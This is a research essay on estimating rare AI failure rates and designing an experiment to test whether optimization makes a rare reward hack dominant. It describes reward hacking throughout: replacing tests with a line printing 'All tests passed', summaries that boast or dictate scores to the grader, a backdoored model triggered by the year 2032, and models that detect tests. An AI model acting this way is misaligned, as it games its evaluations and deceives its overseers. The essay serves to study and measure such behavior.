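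Importance sampling could help show whether a cheat that dominates after training was already present in the starting model, which the training experiments left open. The trained model can serve as the altered model because it produces the cheat constantly. Researchers would sample cheats from it and calculate how likely the starting model was to write each one. If training had settled on a single wording, the result would cover only that wording, but it would still give a lower limit on how often the starting model produces the cheat.

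The blog post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a method that needs fewer rollouts. It measures the failure rate in versions of the model partway between the original and one that fails often, then extends the trend back to the original. The logarithm of the failure rate followed a straight line where the rate was below 50%, but the post notes that this is an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

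Other methods approach a rare failure in stages. A one-in-a-million event may be the last of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The tester draws a sample, keeps the tenth that came closest to failing, creates variations on those, and repeats. Multiplying the shares together gives the overall probability:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach to estimate how often random prompts make a model write excessively long answers. It required as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals. Because the prompts were artificial, the researchers warn that the probabilities are for comparing models and don't show how often real users would see the problem.

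Working in stages requires a measure of how close an output is to failing. If the failure is an answer of 10,000 words, length is such a measure, since an answer of 5,000 words is closer to failing than one of 50. It is much harder to measure how close a program is to replacing its tests with a line that prints "All tests passed". Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, look for signs of an approaching failure in the model's internal state while it is still writing, then shift their sampling toward the partial answers that seem closest to failing. The ideal guide would be the exact chance that a partial answer ends in failure, but as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, that chance at the first word is the number the researchers are trying to find. If a failure gives no sign until it happens,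 working in stages offers little advantage over plain sampling.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Some failures depend more on a rare input than on which answer the model happens to sample. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives the extreme example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing it on today's inputs would not reveal the failure, however many answers the testers sampled.

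In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem. They used language models with one, two or four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and drew random inputs from a distribution they had specified exactly. The model always returned its most likely next token. The task was to estimate how often it would return a particular token, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using far too few inputs to expect to see that token.

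They compared two approaches. The first, importance sampling applied to inputs instead of answers, searches for inputs that produce the target token and then corrects for how much the search overrepresents them. The second, *activation extrapolation*, does not need to find such an input. It records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to those states, and calculates how often states drawn from that distribution would produce the token.

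Quadratic Logit Decomposition, a version of activation extrapolation, splits the model's internal state on each input into a part that favors the target token and a remainder. It then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even though none of the real inputs did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that they often don't, which tends to make the method overestimate the probability of rare events.

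Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two approaches in Wu and Hilton's experiments, but Hilton argues in his talk that methods based on a model's internals are more promising in the long run. The 2032 example suggests why, since a search has to find the trigger by chance, whereas the mechanism that responds to it is already inside the model. His argument concerns much larger models than those in the experiments, and it has not yet been demonstrated.

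Parulekar and Liu found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. They developed a method that works in stages on the model's internal state. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it was more accurate than the older Quadratic Logit Decomposition in the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. For a possible catastrophe, a tester might reasonably prefer the method with the larger average error if its errors are mostly overestimates.

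These experiments are a long way from measuring reward hacking in a modern model. A program can check whether a model's next token is a certain word, but deciding whether a 500-line program cheats on its tests usually requires a judge. Nobody can write down the exact distribution of what users will ask, either.

### Failures that nobody has listed

All the methods so far need someone to say what counts as a failure. But the classic claim is partly about failures nobody has thought of, which no one can count in advance. Researchers can still estimate how many failures belong to types that have not yet appeared.

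The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, needs only a sorted list of the failures so far:

chance that the next failure is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / total failures

Suppose reviewers find 200 bad summaries and sort them as follows:

| Failure type | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Padding | 120 |
| Invented quotations | 50 |
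| Answers the wrong question | 18 |
| Two other types | 3 each |
| Six other types | 1 each |

Six types appeared once, so the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 6/200, or 3%. If 2% of summaries are bad, unseen types make up about 0.06% of all summaries, or one in 1,700.

This works because the next failure can be treated much like one picked at random from the 200. The picked failure's type is missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the six types that appeared once, so the chance of that is 6 in 200. The chance that the next failure's type is missing from the first 200 is nearly the same.

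Because there are only six such types, the estimate is uncertain by about one percentage point either way. An estimate of zero would not prove that the list was complete, since a type that makes up 1% of failures has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 200. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the missing 3% might be harmless or might include the worst failure.

The estimate depends on how reviewers sort failures into types. Reviewers who divide padding into ten subtypes will find more types that appear only once. If they mistakenly label one familiar failure in 50 as a new type, they add four such types and raise the estimate from 3% to 5%. Fixed rules like the ones in Thaman's benchmark undercount new types, because they can only assign outputs to categories that already exist. Someone has to read the outputs without being limited to those categories.

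Williams and colleagues automated that kind of open-ended search. When they ran it on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, it found the browser-as-calculator trick, which would have been a new type of failure before that model's release. A search of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new types, though the researchers had said in advance that they did not expect to detect new behaviors rarer than about 0.003%. They describe the GPT-5.1 result as limited evidence of the search's sensitivity, because it rests on one fairly common behavior that they already knew about. Planting several rare and varied failures would be a stronger test.

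The most important limit of the Good-Turing estimate is that it assumes the next failure comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Optimization changes that distribution. If an unseen type of failure has a high proxy reward, its share will grow as optimization pressure rises, and the original 3% cannot be used to predict how large that share will become.

Best-of-n selection makes no output more than n times as likely, which limits how common unseen types of failure can become. If they make up 0.06% of the starting model's summaries, they can make up at most 0.6% at n = 10 and 6% at n = 100. Beyond n ≈ 1,700 the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so reviewers would have to collect and sort a new set of failures at each stage of training. A rise in the number of types seen only once would be a sign that training was producing failures missing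 from the earlier lists. A fall would be harder to interpret, because it would also happen if one failure had become so common that few others appeared in the sample.

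## What experiment would test the classic claim?

The studies so far used different tasks, evaluators and measures, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues against fitting a single law to such incompatible experiments. To test the classic claim, a single study would need to raise optimization pressure in steps, keep the outputs from every step, score them, and sort them by failure type. It could repeat the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues with summaries of online posts, since a person can check a short summary against its post in a minute or two.

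### The optimization runs

A large reward model trained on human comparisons would serve as the gold model. It would label comparisons to train two smaller proxies, one on 10,000 comparisons and one on 90,000, so that the first has more flaws. The gold model should come from a different model family than the proxies, as it does in *Rubric Dropout*, to make shared mistakes less likely.

For best-of-n, the starting model writes 60,000 summaries of each of 500 posts, or 30 million in all. The researchers divide each post's summaries into groups of n and keep the winner of each group. The same pool gives 30,000 winners at n = 1,000, 3,000 at n = 10,000 and 500 at n = 60,000. With 500 winners, if the share with a given failure type is near 50%, its standard error is about 2 percentage points, which is usually precise enough to tell whether that type has become dominant.

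For reinforcement learning, the researchers train on posts outside the 500-post test set, with five random seeds per setting, and save the model every 20 steps. Each saved model writes ten summaries of each test post. One extra set of runs optimizes directly against the gold model. If a failure type grows just as fast in those runs, it can't be caused by errors that only the proxy makes.

The researchers record the KL divergence, the proxy reward, and either n or the training step. They also vary the number of attempts per post during training. *SimHack* (2026), a study of models learning to write code, found that more attempts per prompt can make reward hacking start sooner, probably because a rare exploit is more likely to turn up.

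Using several measures matters because a change can look sudden on one and gradual on another. In the earlier calculation, for example, the one-in-a-million failure seems to take over abruptly when plotted against the penalty weight, but the change would look fairly steady against KL.

### Sorting the outputs

The researchers would publish a list of failure types before they look at any optimized outputs. Several published lists can supply candidates. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, divide exploits into four levels, according to whether a model exploits surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment in which the test runs. *RH-Detect* (2026) groups the behaviors in eleven public datasets into six broad categories. *HARVE* (2026) has a more specific list for legal answers, including made-up sources and good answers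 to the wrong question. For summaries, the list might be:

| Failure type | A summary counts if |
|---|---|
| Padding | cutting a third of its words would lose no information |
| Stock template | its sentence pattern recurs in at least 5% of summaries of other posts |
| Invented detail | it contains a statement that the post does not support |
| Wrong subject | it covers something other than the post |
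| Flattery or pleading | it praises, apologizes to or begs the reader |
| Boast | it contains a claim that it is accurate, approved or highly rated |
| Instruction to the grader | it requests or dictates a score |
| Other | it is bad in a way that no other rule covers |

A model that can only write summaries has no environment to tamper with, so testing for tampering would require a second version of the study in which the model writes programs and can edit the tests.

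A summary can belong to several types, and the rule for choosing one can determine the study's result. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) classified the mistakes twelve language models made on math problems. Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one type, and the classifier gave each of these the first matching type it tested for. Changing the order of the tests moved one type's share of failures from 26% to 76%. The summary study should record every type that applies, and call a type dominant only if it appears in more than half of all outputs.

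The open category matters because researchers have a poor record of predicting what optimization will produce. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them, including one that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. The collection includes only surprising cases, so it can't show how common such behavior is, but it does show that a closed list would miss some behaviors.

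Two people would take half of the posts, read everything in the open category, group similar failures, and write a rule for each new type. They would then apply the rules to the other half. Otherwise they might define a type around a few odd outputs and overestimate how common it is. They would also apply each new rule to the starting model's outputs, since a failure can look new only because nobody had a name for it.

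A judge model can do most of the sorting, but people should check a sample at every level of optimization pressure. They should see the summaries in random order, without the scores or the settings that produced them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) shows why these checks are needed. It used GPT-5.5 to judge whether models had been deceptive about their reward hacks. GPT-5.5 agreed with a human annotator on 87% of a 150-case sample, but it classed 35% of the full set of 491 cases as deceptive, while the annotator classed 24% of the sample that way.

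The experiment also has to report agreement separately for each type of failure, because a single average can hide low agreement on one type. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two passes by judge models agreed on 90% of the outputs without a failure, but on none of the outputs in a category for early errors that spread unnoticed through the reasoning.

Different people would rate severity, without seeing the failure types. They might estimate how many slightly wordy summaries would do as much harm as the one they are rating. Unlike a seven-point scale, this measure has no upper limit, so a disaster could score a million. *Incident-Arena* (2026) separates attempts, exploits and successful exploits. How far an exploit got is different from its severity, since a successful exploit can still be harmless. In a version of the study with programs, it would be worth recording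 both, because failed attempts can give early warning.

### Was the failure rare before?

Suppose a *switch* means that a failure type goes from less than one in 1,000 of the starting model's outputs to more than half of the optimized outputs. Any such threshold is arbitrary, so the researchers should also report results with the starting threshold set at one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Researchers can use the pool of 30 million summaries to measure the base rate of any failure type that a program or judge can find reliably. A type with no examples in the pool has an average base rate below about one in 10 million. If reinforcement learning produces a type missing from the pool, the researchers can use importance sampling to calculate how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's versions of it. They need base rates for individual posts as well as an average, since a failure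 that is rare overall may be common on a few posts.

The base rates also help predict which failure appears first. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on math problems, with another model judging its answers. For each kind of degenerate answer, they multiplied how often the starting model gave it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first kind in only six. The product did not predict what happened afterward, because in several runs a kind with a higher acceptance rate eventually overtook the first one.

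Luo and colleagues used a related rule for their robots, under which a failure should become more common if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it competes with. The rule gave the right prediction in all nine of their main studies, and they had made seven of those predictions before training.

The summary study could also test the premise that people get little warning. One team would see only the outputs at low pressure and predict each type's share at high pressure. Best-of-n guarantees some warning. Best-of-60,000 can't make any output more than 60 times as likely as best-of-1,000 does, so a failure type that makes up half of the winners at n = 60,000 must already make up at least 0.8% at n = 1,000. That is about four in 500 winners, so people who read 500 winning summaries would very probably see at least one, though they might not recognize its importance. Reinforcement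 learning has no such guarantee, so it would test the premise better.

### Planting a flaw

The study may find no switch because none occurred or because its method couldn't detect one. The researchers can separate these explanations by planting a flaw that should cause a switch and checking whether the method detects the switch.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws by adding a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself:

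proxy reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

Because they recorded the ordinary score separately, they could estimate when the model began to exploit the bonus. They tried four features on each of two datasets. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between about step 68 and step 478. In the other two it never did, and the researchers suspect that the features were too rare for it to discover. A planted flaw is therefore useful as a control only if its base rate is known.

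For best-of-n, the researchers would pick faults that the starting model already commits at different rates, such as ending with an irrelevant question or a string of punctuation. They would count each fault in the pool and give it a bonus large enough to beat any summary without it. If a fault is equally common on every post, its share of the winners should be:

| Base rate | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 60,000 |
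|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.8% |

The sorting procedure should reproduce these shares without anyone telling the judges or human checkers what to look for. The last row shows a limit of the study. A natural flaw with a base rate of one in a million could not become dominant within this range of n, so its absence would not be evidence about what happens at larger n.

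In reinforcement learning, researchers can set a failure's base rate. Lyu and colleagues briefly trained their starting model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each degenerate pattern. They counted exploitation as having begun when a pattern's share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems, but in none of the three runs without them. Repeating the experiment with progressively lower base rates would show how rare a failure has to be for exploitation not to begin within a given length of training.

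The planted faults should include some that are not on the fixed list, to test the open category too. For at least one fault, the researchers should build the same bonus into the gold model. The fault will then not show in the gold curve, and only the human checks can find it. Something like this may have happened in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. A model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without a bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator on such benchmarks shares some of the preferences that training exploited.

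### Four possible results

The classic claim competes with simpler explanations for the same falling gold curve. In the table, log-odds are for the failure type that grows most:

| Hypothesis | Mean gold reward | Shares of failure types | Log-odds | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform decline | Rises, then falls | Hardly change | Nearly flat | Most outputs get slightly worse |
| More of the same failures | Rises, then falls | A common type grows, for example from 10% to 60% | Rise from a high start, here from −2.2 to 0.4 | About the same per failure |
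| A rare type becomes dominant | May fall, stay level or rise | One type goes from under 0.1% to over 50% | Rise from below −6.9 to above 0 | Anything from trivial to severe |
| A type unseen in the starting model appears | May fall, stay level or rise | A type missing from the pool appears during training | Start below about −16 | Anything from trivial to severe |

The gold reward column barely separates the hypotheses. In the last two rows, gold reward depends on whether the gold model detects the failure and on what happens to the other outputs. Only reinforcement learning can produce the result in the last row, because best-of-n can only select outputs already in the pool. A type of failure that first appears in training would still have to make up more than half of all outputs to be dominant.

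These hypotheses can be true together. Padding might increase on most posts while boasts come to dominate on a few, so the researchers should plot shares for individual posts and training runs before averaging them.

The strongest evidence against the classic claim would be a study in which gold reward clearly fell and the method found the planted flaws, but no natural type of flaw with a low base rate grew beyond a few percent. If gold reward didn't fall, a defender could say that the pressure was too low. If it fell because of padding, or because every summary got slightly worse, the study would have produced ordinary overoptimization without the change in kind that the classic claim predicts.

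A switch in several training runs would be evidence against critics who expect errors in learned goals to stay small, and the evidence would be stronger if the failures were more severe. If half of the summaries contained a harmless boast, the claim about kinds of failure would be right at this level of pressure, but the experiment would not have tested the premise that the failure is severe. If forecasters had predicted the switch from outputs at low pressure, the result would also support Garfinkel's view that people will probably see milder versions of a problem first.

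Before the study begins, both sides should write down how likely they think a switch is in the tested range. Suppose a defender of the classic claim says 60% and a critic says 10%. Finding a switch would then favor the defender's view by six to one, and finding none would favor the critic's by a little over two to one (90 to 40). If the defender also says 10%, the two make the same prediction, and neither should present the result as a victory.

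After a switch, the researchers can penalize the new dominant failure and repeat the run. Yudkowsky predicted that a similar failure will often replace it. In two of their runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploited pattern, and another took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. This supports his prediction more than Thaman's benchmark did, but it was an easy test because Lyu and colleagues had taught the starting model all 14 patterns, so replacements were readily available. The summary study would test the prediction on a model with natural base rates.

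### Where does one failure type end and another begin?

Suppose that 20% of optimized summaries claim that experts approved them, another 20% that editors checked them, and another 20% that readers loved them. If the researchers count these claims as three types, none is dominant, but if they count them all as boasts, that single type appears in 60% of summaries. Merging types can also make a switch disappear. If the researchers combine boasts with padding as "text that adds nothing", and 10% of the starting model's summaries were padded, the combined type was not rare to begin with.

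Published work has the same problem. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 914 cases in which a coding system changed the right part of a program but still failed to fix it. In 40% of them, the system had abandoned or damaged its own earlier progress. Another 33% were errors of meaning, such as calling the wrong function. The paper describes both groups as reaching the right place and producing incorrect code, and separates them by how closely the edits resemble the correct fix. Neither group is a majority, but merging them would create one that contains 73% of the cases.

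Failures of the same *type* are supposed to share a mechanism, which suggests a way to sort them by experiment. If correcting one flaw in the score removes the advantage of two kinds of output, they belong to the same type. Luo and colleagues made such a correction by returning the objects the robot had not been asked to touch to their original places in the simulation, then scoring the new images. The average score for opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the score for opening the right one hardly changed (0.64 to 0.61). All the wrong-drawer failures had been getting credit for moving something the instruction did not mention, so it makes sense to treat them as one type.

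For the boasts, the researchers could change the proxy so that it gives no reward for claims about experts. If claims about editors lose their advantage too, both kinds of claim probably exploit the same flaw. This test is harder with a learned reward model, where one correction can change many scores at once. The researchers should therefore choose a broad and a narrow version of the list in advance, report results for both, and treat a switch that appears in only one version as weak evidence.

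People also have to be able to apply the boundaries consistently. Researchers usually measure this with κ (kappa), which is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Some published figures are:

| Task | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| Native speakers and a judge model on whether a math answer is correct | 0.93 |
| The same raters on whether the model noticed a key detail and then dropped it | 0.09 |
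| Two people on whether the model noticed the detail and then dropped it | 0.66 |
| Two people on three broad classes of coding failure | 0.80 |

The first three figures come from Beesetty and the last from Kim and colleagues. People could apply the failure type fairly consistently (third row), so the second row doesn't mean that the type is too vague to use. The main problem was the judge model's instructions. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions that people had received, its agreement with the second group of people rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

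People also disagree about boundary cases. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators reached a κ of only 0.37 on a category for repeated or stalled progress, so the researchers wrote a more explicit rule. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports initial agreement of 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous cases. Another check of its failure types found agreement of 0.65 and 0.72 on two datasets.

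*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes an automated process for revising a list of categories. Four language models label the same records, then merge, add or rename categories until average agreement reaches 0.75 or they reach the limit on rounds. But high agreement doesn't prove that the categories are the right ones. Merging boasts with padding would probably raise agreement while removing the distinction the study needs. The researchers should settle the list on a separate set of outputs, before anyone knows which version favors the classic claim.

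A judge can also raise false alarms by confusing one kind of failure with another, which distorts estimates of low base rates. If 40% of the starting model's summaries are padded and the judge mislabels one padded summary in 20 as a boast, boasts will seem to make up at least 2% of outputs, however rare they really are.

### Failures that judges cannot recognize

Sorting outputs works only if somebody can tell which ones are bad. A summary may contain a false medical claim that neither the gold model nor an ordinary reader notices. In tasks with several steps, the final output may not contain the evidence of a failure. For one task in *BAITBENCH*, the judges identified all 41 agreed cases of reward hacking from the record of the agent's actions, because the final code did not show the hacking directly. A version of the study that used programs would therefore have to keep these records.

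A dominant failure is easier to catch than a rare one because only a few outputs need to be examined closely. If more than half of the outputs fail in the same way, a random sample of ten will include at least one failure more than 99.9% of the time. Experts could spend an hour checking every claim in each of 20 summaries at the highest pressure, then compare their verdicts with the ordinary checkers'. If the experts find a failure in 12 summaries and the ordinary checkers found it in only two, the study's main figures are far too low.

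The human checkers could also rate how hard each failure was to identify, as annotators did in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026). If the failures they find become harder to spot as optimization pressure rises, the checkers are probably also missing more. Some failures may be impossible for any expert to recognize, and the study can't estimate how common those are.

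Disagreements are worth checking because the task itself may be wrong. Beesetty found that, on some math problems in Bengali and Chinese, a judge model reported one type of failure far more often than people did. The translations had dropped a phrase needed to reach the reference answer, so models were often marked wrong after solving the problem as written. In the summary study, a damaged or shortened post could make a faithful summary look like a failure.

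### From present models to stronger ones

A result from one model applies directly only to that model, its proxies and the range of optimization pressure tested. To learn how far it extends, the researchers could repeat the study with starting models of four sizes from the same family. They would use results from the three smaller models to forecast each failure type's share in the largest, then compare the forecast with the measured share.

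Wang, Tian and colleagues predict that more capable models will move from exploiting surface features toward manipulating evaluators and environments. The repeated study could show whether the dominant failure moves up their four levels as models grow. Results on model size have been mixed so far.

Model sizes would be easier to compare if each model were given tasks chosen so that all the models had similar honest success rates. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 matched pairs of experiments on hard and easy problems. Seven pairs had exploitation only on the hard problems, and none had it only on the easy ones. Their training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, so an accepted exploit stands out more when honest attempts usually fail. A stronger model might therefore exploit less on the same tasks just because it finds them easier.

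The other precaution is to ask each model to produce each type of failure. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked their 4-billion-parameter model to use the features they had planted, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them but only 66% of the time for a strict format, which was also the feature whose use grew most slowly after exploitation began. If a small model can't produce a failure even on request, the failure's absence during training is weak evidence about a larger model that can. There is better evidence that the score does not favor a failure when the small model can produce it easily but optimization never makes it common.

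A successful forecast for a model ten times larger would be some reason to trust a forecast for the next tenfold increase. It would not cover a model that recognizes the study as a test and behaves differently in it, or a model with new options, such as a summarizer that gains access to the file holding its scores. To find out which failures that access makes likely, the researchers would have to repeat the study with the access granted in an isolated copy of the system.
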